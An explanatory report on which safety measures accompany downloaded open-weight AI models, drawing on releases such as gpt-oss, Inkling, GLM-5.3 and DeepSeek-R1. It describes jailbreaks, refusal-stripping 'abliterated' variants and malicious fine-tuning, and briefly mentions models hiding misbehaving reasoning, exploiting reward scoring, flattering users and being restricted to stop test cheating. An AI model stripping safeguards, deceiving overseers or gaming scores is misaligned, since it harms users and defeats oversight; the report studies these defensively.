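# Safety work left to recipients of partially released AI models

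## Which safeguards come with the weights and which do not

Once training ends, the AI model behind a chatbot is a very large file of numbers called weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines weights as the mathematical parameters that allow a model to process inputs and generate outputs. Anyone who has the file can run, study and change the model. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Meta and OpenAI, have published weights for anyone to download, and models released this way are usually called open-weight models. People often call them "open source" instead, though most of these developers withhold the training data and training code, and Meta attaches restrictive licence conditions to its Llama models.

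A developer that offers a chatbot to the public protects it with filters, account controls and staff, but a download of the model's weights normally comes with none of these. This makes the download a partial release. The recipient, meaning anyone who obtains the weights and hosts, adapts or builds on them, gets the model without some of the protection the developer uses.

### One request through a hosted service

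Suppose a user asks a commercial chatbot which household cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed. The user may be a worried parent or someone who intends harm, and the service can handle the question at several points.

The first safeguard is the user's account, which lets the operator limit how many requests each person sends, close the account, and apply different restrictions to different users. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the protections around GPT-6 Astra, including a stricter refusal boundary for accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk. The company's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes separate limits for users whom OpenAI believes to be under 18.

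The question then goes through an input filter. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, for example, runs each prompt through an ensemble of classification models that look for particular categories of harmful content. A separate model that classifies requests or answers as allowed or not allowed is called a guard model. If the question passes, the service puts a system prompt before it, which gives the model standing instructions about the role it should play and the subjects it should avoid. Users usually can't see these instructions.

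The question then reaches the model itself, whose answer depends largely on refusal training. A language model first learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. Its developer then fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset for a particular purpose. In refusal training, that dataset contains examples of requests and suitable responses, some of them refusals, and the tendency to decline certain requests becomes part of the weights. Asked about the cleaning products, a well-trained model would probably name the dangerous combinations as a warning and decline to help anyone make the gas on purpose.

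Refusal training does not stop every jailbreak, a prompt written to make a model answer what it would otherwise refuse. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests on the model without the production safeguards and noted in the system card that the results measure only one layer of its protection.

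An output filter checks the answer before the user sees it, since a harmless-looking question can lead to a harmful answer. The service also logs the exchange, and Microsoft checks each customer's usage for patterns, such as how often harmful content appears and how severe it is. When the software flags something, authorised Microsoft employees may read the prompt and answer, from secured workstations and with a manager's approval, and confirm or correct the classification. Customers approved for modified monitoring skip this human review, so even a hosted service does not always apply every safeguard. For tasks in which Astra uses tools, OpenAI has added classifiers that check its reasoning and actions and stop work that looks unauthorised.

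| Step | What it does | After a download |
|---|---|---|
| Account check | Identifies users, limits or blocks them | Stays behind |
| Input filter | Classifies the request | Stays behind, unless the developer publishes a guard model separately |
| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions | The recipient writes its own or adapts a published one |
| Trained refusals | Make the model decline some requests | Travel in the weights, where any holder can weaken them |
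| Output filter | Classifies the answer | Stays behind, with the same exception as the input filter |
| Logging | Records use and reveals patterns of abuse | Stays behind |
| Human review | Checks what the software flags | Stays behind |

A model's tendency to refuse certain requests comes with the weights because it is encoded in them. So does any gap in the model's knowledge that the developer created by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Both are model-level safeguards. The other steps in the table are system-level safeguards, which the recipient has to rebuild. OpenAI acknowledges this for two of its own open-weight models in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that anyone with access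 to the model can trivially disable such external tools.

### What a partial release can leave out

Bengio and colleagues sort releases by which components a developer shares and on what terms. Their seven levels range from models that nobody outside the company can use to models whose weights, data and code anyone may take without restriction. A recipient planning safety work would find it more useful to know which protections are missing.

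A base model has gone through only the first phase of training. It continues whatever text it receives, and because nobody has trained it to refuse, it may continue harmful text as readily as harmless text. Its recipient has to add both the refusals and the surrounding system, including any filters. Chat models released without their filters, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss models, have already been trained to refuse, so the recipient has to build only the surrounding system.

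Variants with the refusals removed usually come from third parties, who alter published weights and upload the result. In July 2026 the model-sharing platform Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic", according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). These tags mean that someone has removed the safeguards. A recipient who picks such a variant for its speed or small size, without reading the label closely, loses the model's refusals, which are the only safeguard of the hosted service that normally comes with a download.

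Weights can also arrive with their refusals intact but without evaluation results, documentation or testing tools. These omissions do not make the model behave worse, but the recipient cannot know how well the refusals work, in which languages or against which attacks, without running the tests again. One download may have several of these gaps. For example, a chat model compressed by a stranger may come with no filters and no record of how compression affected its behaviour.

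Giving vetted users a hosted model with fewer safeguards is different from giving them the weights. OpenAI's Daybreak Blue programme, for example, gives security defenders access to more of Astra's cyber capability, but the weights stay on OpenAI's servers.

### Four recipients and what each controls

Debate about open models tends to focus on the developer. Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang (2024) argue in *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* that it often overlooks those who adapt, host and build on the model afterwards. The paper grew out of a workshop that the non-profit Partnership on AI held with the code-sharing platform GitHub.

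A hosting company, which runs the model on its own machines and sells access to it, is the recipient closest to the developer's original position. It can identify customers, log and filter their traffic, limit their rate of use and block them. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) describes these as the means of intervention that remote access provides. A platform that only offers files for download has far fewer controls. It can set rules for uploads and remove a file, but it cannot see what people do with the copies. Hugging Face offers both hosting and downloads.

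A fine-tuner adapts the weights, for example to medical notes or to a language that the developer neglected. Its choice of training data can make the model safer or less safe, sometimes unintentionally. The fine-tuner can test and document the new version, but it does not see who uses the model unless it also hosts it.

A product builder uses the model in a product, such as a customer-service assistant, and decides on the system prompt, the filters, the tools the model may use and the audience. How much it controls the model depends on where the model runs. A builder that rents access from a hosting company cannot inspect or edit the weights being served, and Solaiman and colleagues warn that models available this way can change without notice. A builder that runs the model on its own servers controls the whole system and pays the full cost of running it.

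An individual who runs a model at home controls everything and has nobody else's safeguards to rely on. Hardware limits which models they can run. Solaiman and colleagues estimated in early 2025 that running Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model locally took at least eight high-end graphics processors, costing at least $200,000 upfront, even at reduced numerical precision. Small models that imitate DeepSeek's R1 could run on a personal computer. Individuals therefore mostly use small or compressed versions, or rent a machine.

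The same organisation may fill more than one of these roles. Where the roles are separate, no single recipient holds all the controls, as Srikumar and colleagues show with sexual images of real people made without their consent. The developer can screen its training data for harmful content, fine-tuners can add content filters, hosting services can enforce rules against models tailored to such images, and application developers can build in detection and a way for users to report abuse. But each party may assume that another has done the work. Srikumar and colleagues cite studies suggesting that work does go undone for this reason, and add that poor documentation can make the problem worse. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, concludes that adapters,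 hosts and deployers each need their own governance because the developer's controls do not come with the weights.

### Why a released copy is out of the developer's reach

Two OpenAI releases from 2025 show how hosting affects a developer's ability to withdraw a faulty model. In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which ran on its own servers. External evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. In August, it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. Casper and colleagues, who draw the comparison, report more than three million monthly downloads of that model from Hugging Face and note that OpenAI had no way to reverse the release. If evaluators had found the same fault in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could have stopped distributing the weights and published a better version, but copies already downloaded would have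 kept working as before.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a hosting developer can do: monitor usage, impose rate limits, detect anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. The developer can do these things because every request to a hosted model passes through its machines. A downloaded copy needs no connection to those machines, so the developer loses all of these controls over that copy.

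Open weights are also harder to patch. A host can roll out a fix to everyone at once, but a developer of open weights can only publish a corrected version, and Bengio and colleagues observe that the developer cannot guarantee users will adopt it. Products built on the old weights keep the flaw until someone replaces those weights.

Bengio and colleagues consider taking a model off a platform a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, although motivated ones can find copies elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* similarly argues for halting downloads to slow a harmful model's spread and offering a safer replacement to make it obsolete sooner. But removal is inconsistent. Hugging Face took down one altered version of Z.AI's GLM-5.3 in early October 2026 that its maker had marketed for offensive cyber use, but Stokel-Walker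 found another altered GLM-5.3 from the same uploader still available in November.

Once the weights are published, the developer can monitor their use only through indirect evidence. Tse and colleagues suggest examining altered copies that people host publicly and inferring likely misuse from abuse of comparable hosted models, but they concede that neither closes the monitoring gap. Safety therefore depends heavily on what happens before publication, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) also points out. For this reason, Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners first evaluated it in controlled settings, then Z.AI opened access through its own interface, and it published the weights last, so that until then it could still have decided to withhold them.

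Because released weights cannot be recalled, the recipient has the advantage of keeping the same version for as long as it likes, without the developer altering or withdrawing it. But the recipient does not get safety fixes automatically. GPT-4o's users got the repaired model without doing anything, while a company running gpt-oss has to learn of a fault, obtain or make a correction, and install it.

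### Protecting one's own users and stopping other holders

Anyone who has an open-weight model can easily disable its filters. Partly for this reason, Casper and colleagues leave filters out of their list of open research problems. The UK AI Security Institute agrees that filters are easy to disable but still recommends them, to protect against accidental harm and unsophisticated misuse and for product builders to use. Both judgements are right because they concern different groups of people.

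A recipient of model weights has some prospect of protecting its own users and preventing misuse of its own service. For example, a company might run a homework helper on downloaded weights that it keeps on its own servers, so pupils can only send and receive text. Some pupils will try to jailbreak the helper and a few may succeed, but they cannot delete the filter, edit the weights or switch off the log. The company has the same control over their access that a developer has in a hosted service, and it can rebuild all the safeguards that did not come with the weights if it has the money and staff.

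Stopping other holders of the same weights from misusing them is a separate aim, and the homework company cannot achieve it. A user it bans needs no skill to download the original model, or a version from which somebody has already removed the refusals. Tse and colleagues distinguish four levels of actor, from ordinary users with off-the-shelf tools to groups with resources comparable to a developer's. They stress that the levels interact, because a capable team can strip the safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to run.

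Srikumar and colleagues draw a similar line between public safety and product safety, which concerns risks to individual users and includes reckless or uninformed use. They look to measures outside the model, such as biosecurity protocols, to counter deliberate misuse. The strongest technical measure available is removing harmful material from the training data, which the developer has to do before release. In joint research with EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute found that this resisted malicious fine-tuning more than ten times as effectively as defences added after training. A recipient can at least avoid adding to the problem by not publishing its own version with weakened safeguards.

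The institute also reports that a few dozen training examples can undo current tamper-resistant training within minutes. This nearly rules out using such training to restrain everyone who holds the weights. It also gives the homework company a reason to control who can alter the files on its servers.

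## What developers test, publish and leave to recipients

The amount of safety work left to a company like the one with the homework helper depends on what the developer did before publishing the weights and how much of that it documented. Developers differ widely on both, and three releases show the range: OpenAI's gpt-oss models of August 2025, the Inkling models that the American company Thinking Machines published in July 2026, and GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai published in August 2026.

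### The gpt-oss model card

OpenAI released gpt-oss in two sizes, with about 117 billion and 21 billion parameters. It called the accompanying document a model card rather than a system card because other organisations would build the systems around the models and add their own protections.

For its basic safety tests, OpenAI sent harmful requests to the models as released and had another language model judge whether the answers broke its policies. On an older set of requests, both models gave safe answers at least 94.7% of the time in every category, but OpenAI considers that set too easy to be informative. Its newer set uses longer, less straightforward conversations that resemble real use. There, the larger model answered safely in 69.2% of cases involving non-violent illegal activity and 81.7% of those involving violent illegal activity. OpenAI's o4-mini did slightly worse on the non-violent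 cases, at 65.8%, but it also has the protection of OpenAI's hosted service.

Known jailbreaks rarely worked on either gpt-oss model, but both were worse than o4-mini at keeping to standing instructions. OpenAI trained them to give priority to a hosting company's system message, then to the developer message from the host's customer, then to whatever the end user types. In one test, the system message forbade the model to say "access granted" unless the user met a secret condition, and the user tried to get the phrase anyway. The larger model resisted in 78.0% of attempts and the smaller in 63.9%, against 91.7% for o4-mini. OpenAI concluded that builders may be less able to stop jailbreaks through the system message than OpenAI is with o4-mini, but noted that they can fine-tune gpt-oss against the jailbreaks they encounter. If a homework company relies on a system prompt alone to keep its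 helper on schoolwork, some pupils will probably get round it, especially if the company chooses the smaller model to save money.

The card also warns about the models' chain of thought, the reasoning text they produce before an answer. OpenAI had found that training a model directly against "bad thoughts" could teach it to hide them while still misbehaving, so it did not train gpt-oss this way. As a result, the reasoning is useful for recipients to monitor, but it can contain invented material or language that breaks OpenAI's policies, and builders should filter or summarise it before showing it to users.

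The models often made factual errors without web access. On SimpleQA, a set of about four thousand short factual questions, the larger model answered 78.2% incorrectly and the smaller 91.4%. OpenAI expected small models to know less and noted that browsing tends to help. For a homework helper, these errors may matter more day to day than most of the results on illegal activity.

### Worst-case testing

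These scores describe the models as OpenAI shipped them, but anyone with the weights can retrain the models. In worst-case testing, a developer fine-tunes its own model to comply with harmful requests, as an attacker might, then measures what the altered model can do. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025) introduced the method for gpt-oss under the name malicious fine-tuning.

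OpenAI imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training infrastructure, specialist data and a large computing budget. It tested biology and cybersecurity because it thought fine-tuning could plausibly bring the model up to "High" capability in those areas, a threshold in its framework for tracking severe risks. One part of the training rewarded the model for answering unsafe requests, which produces what developers call a helpful-only model. The other part built up specialist ability. The biology version learned to browse the web and trained on material from human experts, while the cybersecurity version practised on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden string. OpenAI kept both versions private. It fine-tuned only the larger model, so recipients of gpt-oss-20b have no equivalent result.

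OpenAI reported mixed results in biology. It asked models to find the errors in 108 published laboratory procedures, and all of them scored below the 42% median of 19 scientists with doctorates. They also scored below the 80th-percentile expert score of 36.4% on a new troubleshooting test using 52 procedures that are not available online. But on multiple-choice questions about practical knowledge usually learned only by working in the field, every model beat the 80th-percentile expert score of 63%, though none reached the 80% that experts achieved by consensus.

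In cybersecurity, the altered model scored three percentage points below OpenAI's o3 on capture-the-flag challenges outside its training data. No model completed any of five attacks on a simulated company network, even with hints. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High capability in either area. OpenAI said its capture-the-flag results are probably lower bounds, since better tools around the model could raise them.

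OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with open-weight models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. On long biological questions, gpt-oss had web access, while the rival models had neither web access nor malicious fine-tuning. These conditions favoured gpt-oss, which strengthens OpenAI's finding that the rivals were already close to it. The comparison also probably understates what an attacker could get out of the rivals, because their developers had not put them through the same fine-tuning.

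Three outside reviewers examined the method: the evaluation group METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. They saw a draft paper and unpublished details of the data, and had an hour to question its authors. They made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers marked as highly urgent. One result was the new test of unpublished laboratory procedures, which a model could not have memorised. OpenAI declined to rerun every evaluation with a stronger set-up that picks the best of several attempts, because it expected little gain. SecureBio also tested the model itself, so the outside evidence on biology includes more than a review of the method.

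Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes fine-tuning both Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests, then testing their chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber capabilities. It reports that the altered models gave no new help with these tasks and remained comparable to other open-weight models, but it gives no scores. Unlike OpenAI's study, it mentions no second stage of training to build specialist skills. The test therefore shows what the models can do once they stop refusing, which is less than a well-funded attacker might achieve. It does cover the smaller model, which OpenAI's study did not.

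Such tests are still rare. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no frontier open-weight model besides gpt-oss whose developer had reported one before release. They also pointed out that models can be changed in ways other than fine-tuning. Merging a model with another, removing parts of it or compressing it can also impair its safety, and neither OpenAI nor Thinking Machines reports testing those changes. Their results may therefore not apply to a copy that a recipient has compressed.

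### No added risk, compared with existing models

Thinking Machines concluded from its tests that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. Its argument is that Inkling would give attackers little extra help because they can already download models at least as capable. The company also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and audio, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful capabilities easier to use.

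This is a sensible way to decide whether to publish a model, but a recipient has to decide whether to use the model in its own product. The homework company needs to know how often its helper will give a distressed pupil dangerous advice, not whether other downloadable models would do so just as often. Thinking Machines did test for such cases. It ran harmful prompts paired with harmless look-alikes in 17 languages, as text, images and audio, and had Handshake AI test conversations about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and child safety. Three other organisations examined general misuse, dangerous technical capabilities and signs that the model might escape human control. But Thinking Machines reports its internal results as in line with other open-weight models, and where outside testers assessed safeguards, they did not find them meaningfully weaker than those models' safeguards. Without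 an error rate, the homework company cannot tell whether the model is safe enough for children.

The models used for comparison also change. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with a version of DeepSeek's R1, and SecureBio found that the maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better. During this work, Alibaba released Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot released Kimi K2. OpenAI compared these too and found both competitive with the altered gpt-oss, although gpt-oss itself had not become safer. OpenAI still said that its release might marginally increase the biological capability available from open models. If each developer accepts a small increase over the last release, the total risk can rise a long way without any single release appearing responsible. Thinking Machines recognises part of this problem. It says that finding a model does not advance dangerous capability is important but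 insufficient, and it expects its approach to change as its models get closer to the frontier.

The finding does help a recipient judge how much security it needs. If someone steals the homework company's copy of Inkling and strips out the refusals, the thief gains little that was not already available. The company still needs to prevent tampering, but it probably does not need the security of a laboratory guarding a uniquely dangerous model.

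### GLM-5.3 and the two-week delay

In a staged release, a developer widens access step by step and can stop if it finds a problem. Thinking Machines describes a path from hosted access for a small group, through monitored access for the public, to open weights. A developer can also let outsiders fine-tune the model on its own servers, which gives them much of the freedom of open weights while the developer can still monitor them and cut them off. Early stages give security teams time to fix weaknesses before attackers have the same model. They also let the developer see how people misuse the model while there is still time to change its safeguards.

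Z.ai used a short version of this process for GLM-5.3 because of the model's skill at attacking software. Z.ai writes in its developer guide *GLM-5.3* (2026) that it added training on finding vulnerabilities and expected the model to get better at finding them, but was surprised when the model began planning complete attacks that chained several weaknesses together. On ExploitBench, which tests the exploitation of real vulnerabilities, the score rose from 24.4% for GLM-5.2 to 54.4% for GLM-5.3. On another test, ExploitGym, the number of attacks completed within a six-hour budget rose from 39 to 130, though Anthropic's Mythos 5 completed 247.

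Z.ai announced the model in mid-August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. Security partners were meant to get access first, but Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026), a newsletter post, reports that subscribers to Z.ai's coding service could already use the model on the day of the announcement. Their requests ran on Z.ai's servers, where the company could screen them. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), a technical review by an Italian firm, dates the release of the weights to 25 August, three days ahead of the deadline. By that account, the delay lasted about eleven days.

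Z.ai may have released the weights of a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, before those of the full GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the weights of Flash, which has about 320 billion parameters, were available while Z.ai still listed the full model's weights as pending. By early September, noze had counted more than four times as many downloads of Flash as of the full model. Delaying the release of the strongest model in a family protects less if most people use a different one. How much less depends on Flash's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and Z.ai's documents on the full model give no figures for that.

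The benefit to defenders is easier to document. Z.ai had been working with several Chinese security teams since GLM-5.2, and after expert review they had identified 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects. Of these, 1,097 were of medium or high severity, and the oldest went back roughly 40 years. Z.ai's developer guide describes a public ledger that tracks each finding through disclosure. But this work began before the delay, and some findings were still undisclosed. Two weeks is enough time for a security partner to start looking for weaknesses in its own systems, but rarely enough for an operating system's maintainers to fix a flaw and all its users to install the fix.

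Z.ai's delay in releasing the weights kept the full model behind the company's controls for a time and left it free to change its mind. Interconnects therefore seems to go too far in arguing that this kind of safety barely matters when open weights are coming from Z.ai or someone else. But the protection was temporary, and Z.ai acknowledged, Axios reports, that its control would end once the weights were public. By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their models most capable of exploiting software, and that requirement continues after launch.

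Casper and colleagues discuss technical arrangements that could provide longer intermediate stages. A developer might keep part of the model on its own servers, tie the model to approved hardware, or distribute it in encrypted form and control which inputs it can process. None of these is ready for a model as large as GLM-5.3, which has 753 billion parameters. Current encryption methods, for instance, can practically handle models with tens of millions of parameters.

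### Which of Z.ai's safeguards came with the weights

According to Interconnects, Z.ai said at launch that it screened requests with a classifier, monitored the model's chain of thought, and had trained the model to behave safely. The classifier and the monitoring ran on Z.ai's own platforms.

Z.ai's model card *GLM-5.3* (2026), which accompanies the download, contains benchmark results and notes on running the model. Neither the card nor the developer guide includes a classifier, a monitoring tool, safety results or advice on what a recipient should add. A recipient should therefore assume that it has received only the trained behaviour in the weights.

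Neither document reports what the security partners found in their evaluation. The weights came out early, which might mean that the evaluation went smoothly, but without the results a recipient cannot tell whether it revealed a problem or whether Z.ai altered the model before publishing it.

The benchmark notes contain some safety information, although Z.ai did not present it as such. To stop the model from cheating, Z.ai restricted it to a short list of websites in several cybersecurity tests, and in one it also removed the history of changes to the code. Anyone planning to give GLM-5.3 internet access and a goal therefore has reason to limit what it can reach. noze rightly praises the detail of the notes, which list the number of tasks, the settings and the software so that others can repeat the tests or dispute them. Z.ai evidently knows how to document an evaluation carefully and did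 so for capability.

Even a well-documented capability claim needs checking. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2, the model before this one, roughly between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, measured it well below the older Opus 4.6 in software engineering. CAISI had written the test itself so that the questions could not have appeared in the training data. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding.

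The table compares the three releases on the basis of OpenAI's model card, Thinking Machines' post and the two Z.ai documents.

| | gpt-oss | Inkling | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety results for the model as released | Scores by category | Summary without scores | None |
| Worst-case fine-tuning | Larger model only, with added specialist training | Both sizes, trained to comply | None reported |
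| Outside evidence | SecureBio's tests and three reviews of the method | Summary of tests by four organisations | No partner findings |
| Advice on safeguards | Add protections around the model, filter visible reasoning, consider fine-tuning against jailbreaks | Do not treat refusals as durable | None |

Other developers have also tested and published unevenly. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, found no common standard for deciding when to release an advanced model openly. As of July 2025, Meta had a safety framework but had published no assessment of its latest open-weight series against it, and the framework did not commit Meta to publishing one. The French developer Mistral offered a framework for moderating what users send to a model, with no further testing of dangerous capabilities. Either company may have changed its practice since. Because a developer can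 have a safety framework without publishing results under it, a recipient has to look for results on the particular model it plans to use.

When a developer publishes little, a government may supply some of the missing information. The US and UK institutes jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Kimi K3 never ran code of its choosing on the target in ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the most capable proprietary models, with their safeguards off, did so in 20 on average. This is useful evidence about the danger Kimi K3 poses to other people's software, but a builder who needs to know how the model would treat a user in crisis will need other evidence.

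### Protections that survive changes to the weights

Fine-tuning can reverse refusal training more easily than it can teach a model knowledge it never acquired. The best-known experiment on filtering training data is *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by O'Brien and colleagues. The UK AI Security Institute's comparison of filtering with defences added after training is based on this study.

Casper and colleagues, who include O'Brien, report that the filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model and substantially reduced its knowledge of biological threats. The filter also discarded many harmless documents. The filtered model withstood thousands of steps of fine-tuning, where each step is one round of adjustments to the weights, but Casper and colleagues note that an attack on that scale may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They are unsure how much the need for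 suitable training material would hinder an attacker.

The results for gpt-oss were less encouraging. OpenAI had removed hazardous biological material from the model's training data, reusing filters from GPT-4o. Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's worst-case study as evidence that this filtering was ineffective, and biology was the area in which the altered gpt-oss-120b showed the most capability. They suggest that success may depend on the details of the filter, which is hard to check because model cards often omit how much data the developer removed. It is also unclear whether larger models, which can learn more from fewer examples, need more thorough filtering. OpenAI's test also differed in giving the altered model a web browser, which could matter.

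A filtered model can still use dangerous information it is given. O'Brien and colleagues found that their model could answer questions about biological threats when the prompt included a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer. A recipient who adds web search or document uploads may therefore undo part of the protection without changing the weights. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to use a browser, so its recipients are likely to add one. Casper and colleagues suspect that models, like people, search less effectively when they have no background in a subject, but they know of no direct test on large models.

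Filtering seems to work best for whole scientific fields. Studies have found it much less durable for narrow scientific topics, or for general tendencies such as toxic language and compliance with harmful requests. Cybersecurity is also difficult to filter because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. Thinking Machines suspects that some dangerous capabilities appear only when a developer trains for them. Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities, but the model's ability to exploit them grew faster than the company expected. A developer that left out attack techniques but kept the material on finding flaws might still produce a model capable of attacks.

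In tamper-resistant training, the developer tries to make later harmful fine-tuning slow or ineffective. Researchers proposing these methods often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. But according to Casper and colleagues, even the best last only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Some researchers have instead tried teaching models false information about hazardous procedures, but the errors can spread to related facts. A recipient building a chemistry tutor would have particular reason to ask whether the developer had done this.

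Good filtering of the training data would help the homework company. A pupil who jailbreaks the helper cannot extract detailed knowledge of pathogens that the model never acquired, and the company's own fine-tuning is unlikely to add that knowledge by accident. Tamper-resistant training would help less, since pupils cannot fine-tune the model anyway. Neither method does much about bullying, self-harm or sexual content, because a model can cause harm in those areas with ordinary knowledge that no developer could sensibly remove. The company still has to test for these harms and build its own protections.

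## How safe the weights are on their own

DeepSeek has provided the clearest measurement of what recipients lose when they get a model's weights without the developer's filters. The company published the weights of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. The supplement to its *Nature* paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), reports how R1 answered the same test questions with and without the filtering DeepSeek recommends for a public service.

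### DeepSeek's risk control system

R1's weights reflect some safety training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. DeepSeek used these to train a reward model, a separate model that scored R1's written reasoning and final answers during training and gave safe responses higher scores. But DeepSeek used rewards of this kind only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final training stage, because it found that using them for longer could lead R1 to exploit the scoring.

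DeepSeek calls the filtering around the model its risk control system. After each turn of a conversation, software compares the user's message with a list of keywords common in discussions of safety and ethics. If a keyword matches, and only then, the software inserts the message and R1's answer into a prewritten prompt and sends it to DeepSeek-V3, the company's general-purpose model. With this prompt, the software gives V3 eleven standards and tells it to explain any risk and list the standards that the answer breaks. The system uses that review to decide whether to retract the exchange.

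DeepSeek published the full review prompt, which recipients can copy, but only described the keyword list. Some of the prompt's standards would suit almost any service, such as those against encouraging self-harm or inventing medical advice. Others reflect DeepSeek's own circumstances, such as those requiring answers to comply with local policies and not explain how to get around network restrictions. DeepSeek advises anyone who builds a service on R1 to add a similar system and adapt the standards to their needs.

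### Results with and without the system

DeepSeek's main test covers 28 subjects under four headings: discrimination, illegal behaviour, harm to people, and ethics in family, school and working life. The company wrote 20 questions on each subject in Chinese and translated them into English, which made 1,120 questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o then classed each answer as unsafe, safe or a rejection. An unsafe answer broke the standards, while a safe answer dealt with the question and gave suitable warnings. A rejection was either an unhelpful refusal from the model or a block by the risk control system. DeepSeek prefers safe answers to rejections because a safe answer can tell the user about the risk.

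To test jailbreaks, DeepSeek randomly combined the questions with templates from a collection of 2,232 jailbreaks. The table shows the results for R1. Its last column is 100% minus the percentages of unsafe answers and rejections.

| | Unsafe | Rejected | Safe and not rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct questions, model alone | 25.2% | 5.6% | 69.2% |
| Direct questions, with the system | 8.5% | 27.3% | 64.2% |
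| Jailbreaks, model alone | 85.9% | 1.9% | 12.2% |
| Jailbreaks, with the system | 4.3% | 87.3% | 8.4% |

On direct questions, the system cut unsafe answers by two-thirds, but the share of safe answers also fell, by five percentage points. If R1 gave much the same answers in both runs, about a quarter of the extra rejections replaced safe answers and the rest replaced unsafe ones. A recipient who copies the system can therefore expect it to block some safe answers on sensitive subjects. The test does not show how often it would block ordinary requests, such as help with an essay, because all the questions were about sensitive subjects.

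The system made a bigger difference on jailbreak prompts. Without it, R1 answered unsafely six times out of seven and almost never refused. With it, nearly every prompt ended in a rejection. The system rejected most of R1's answers to manipulative prompts but did not make R1 any better at handling them. This is usually a good tradeoff for a public service, since few people use a jailbreak template by accident.

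With the system in place, unsafe answers fell from 28.9% to 6.6% on questions about illegal behaviour and from 32.5% to 13.0% on those about harm to people. DeepSeek's claim that R1 performs exceptionally well on illegal behaviour is true only with the system. Without it, R1 had a higher unsafe rate on those questions than GPT-4o (22.5%) and Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5 (14.5%). The company with the homework helper would worry more about harm to people, which includes self-harm, threats and verbal abuse. R1 had its highest unsafe rate there both with and without the system.

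DeepSeek also ran HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests on which a higher score means safer behaviour. Its risk control system raised R1's score from 35.0 to 89.3. Without that system, hiding the model's chain of thought raised the score from 35.0 to 58.0. A recipient can get this smaller improvement by not displaying the reasoning, which is close to what OpenAI advises for gpt-oss.

DeepSeek also translated its questions into 50 languages, producing a test of 9,330 items. R1 scored 74.2% alone and 85.9% with the system. The scoring favours caution, because a safe answer earned five points, a rejection four and an unsafe answer none. A model that refused every question would have scored 80%, more than R1 did alone. DeepSeek concluded that R1 has no obvious weakness in any language, since none fell below 60%, but the scores varied widely. R1 alone scored 84.1% in Urdu and 66.8% in Vietnamese.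 Even with the system it scored only 75.9% in Somali, so the average would overstate its safety for a homework company with Somali-speaking pupils.

### How far to trust the R1 figures

DeepSeek wrote the test questions, assembled the jailbreaks, chose the keywords and gave GPT-4o its grading instructions. The keyword list may therefore fit the test better than it would fit the language of real users, some of whom would describe a dangerous subject without using any listed word, so the 4.3% figure for jailbreaks with the system looks optimistic. The 85.9% figure without it is easier to believe, because DeepSeek had little reason to make its published weights look worse than they were.

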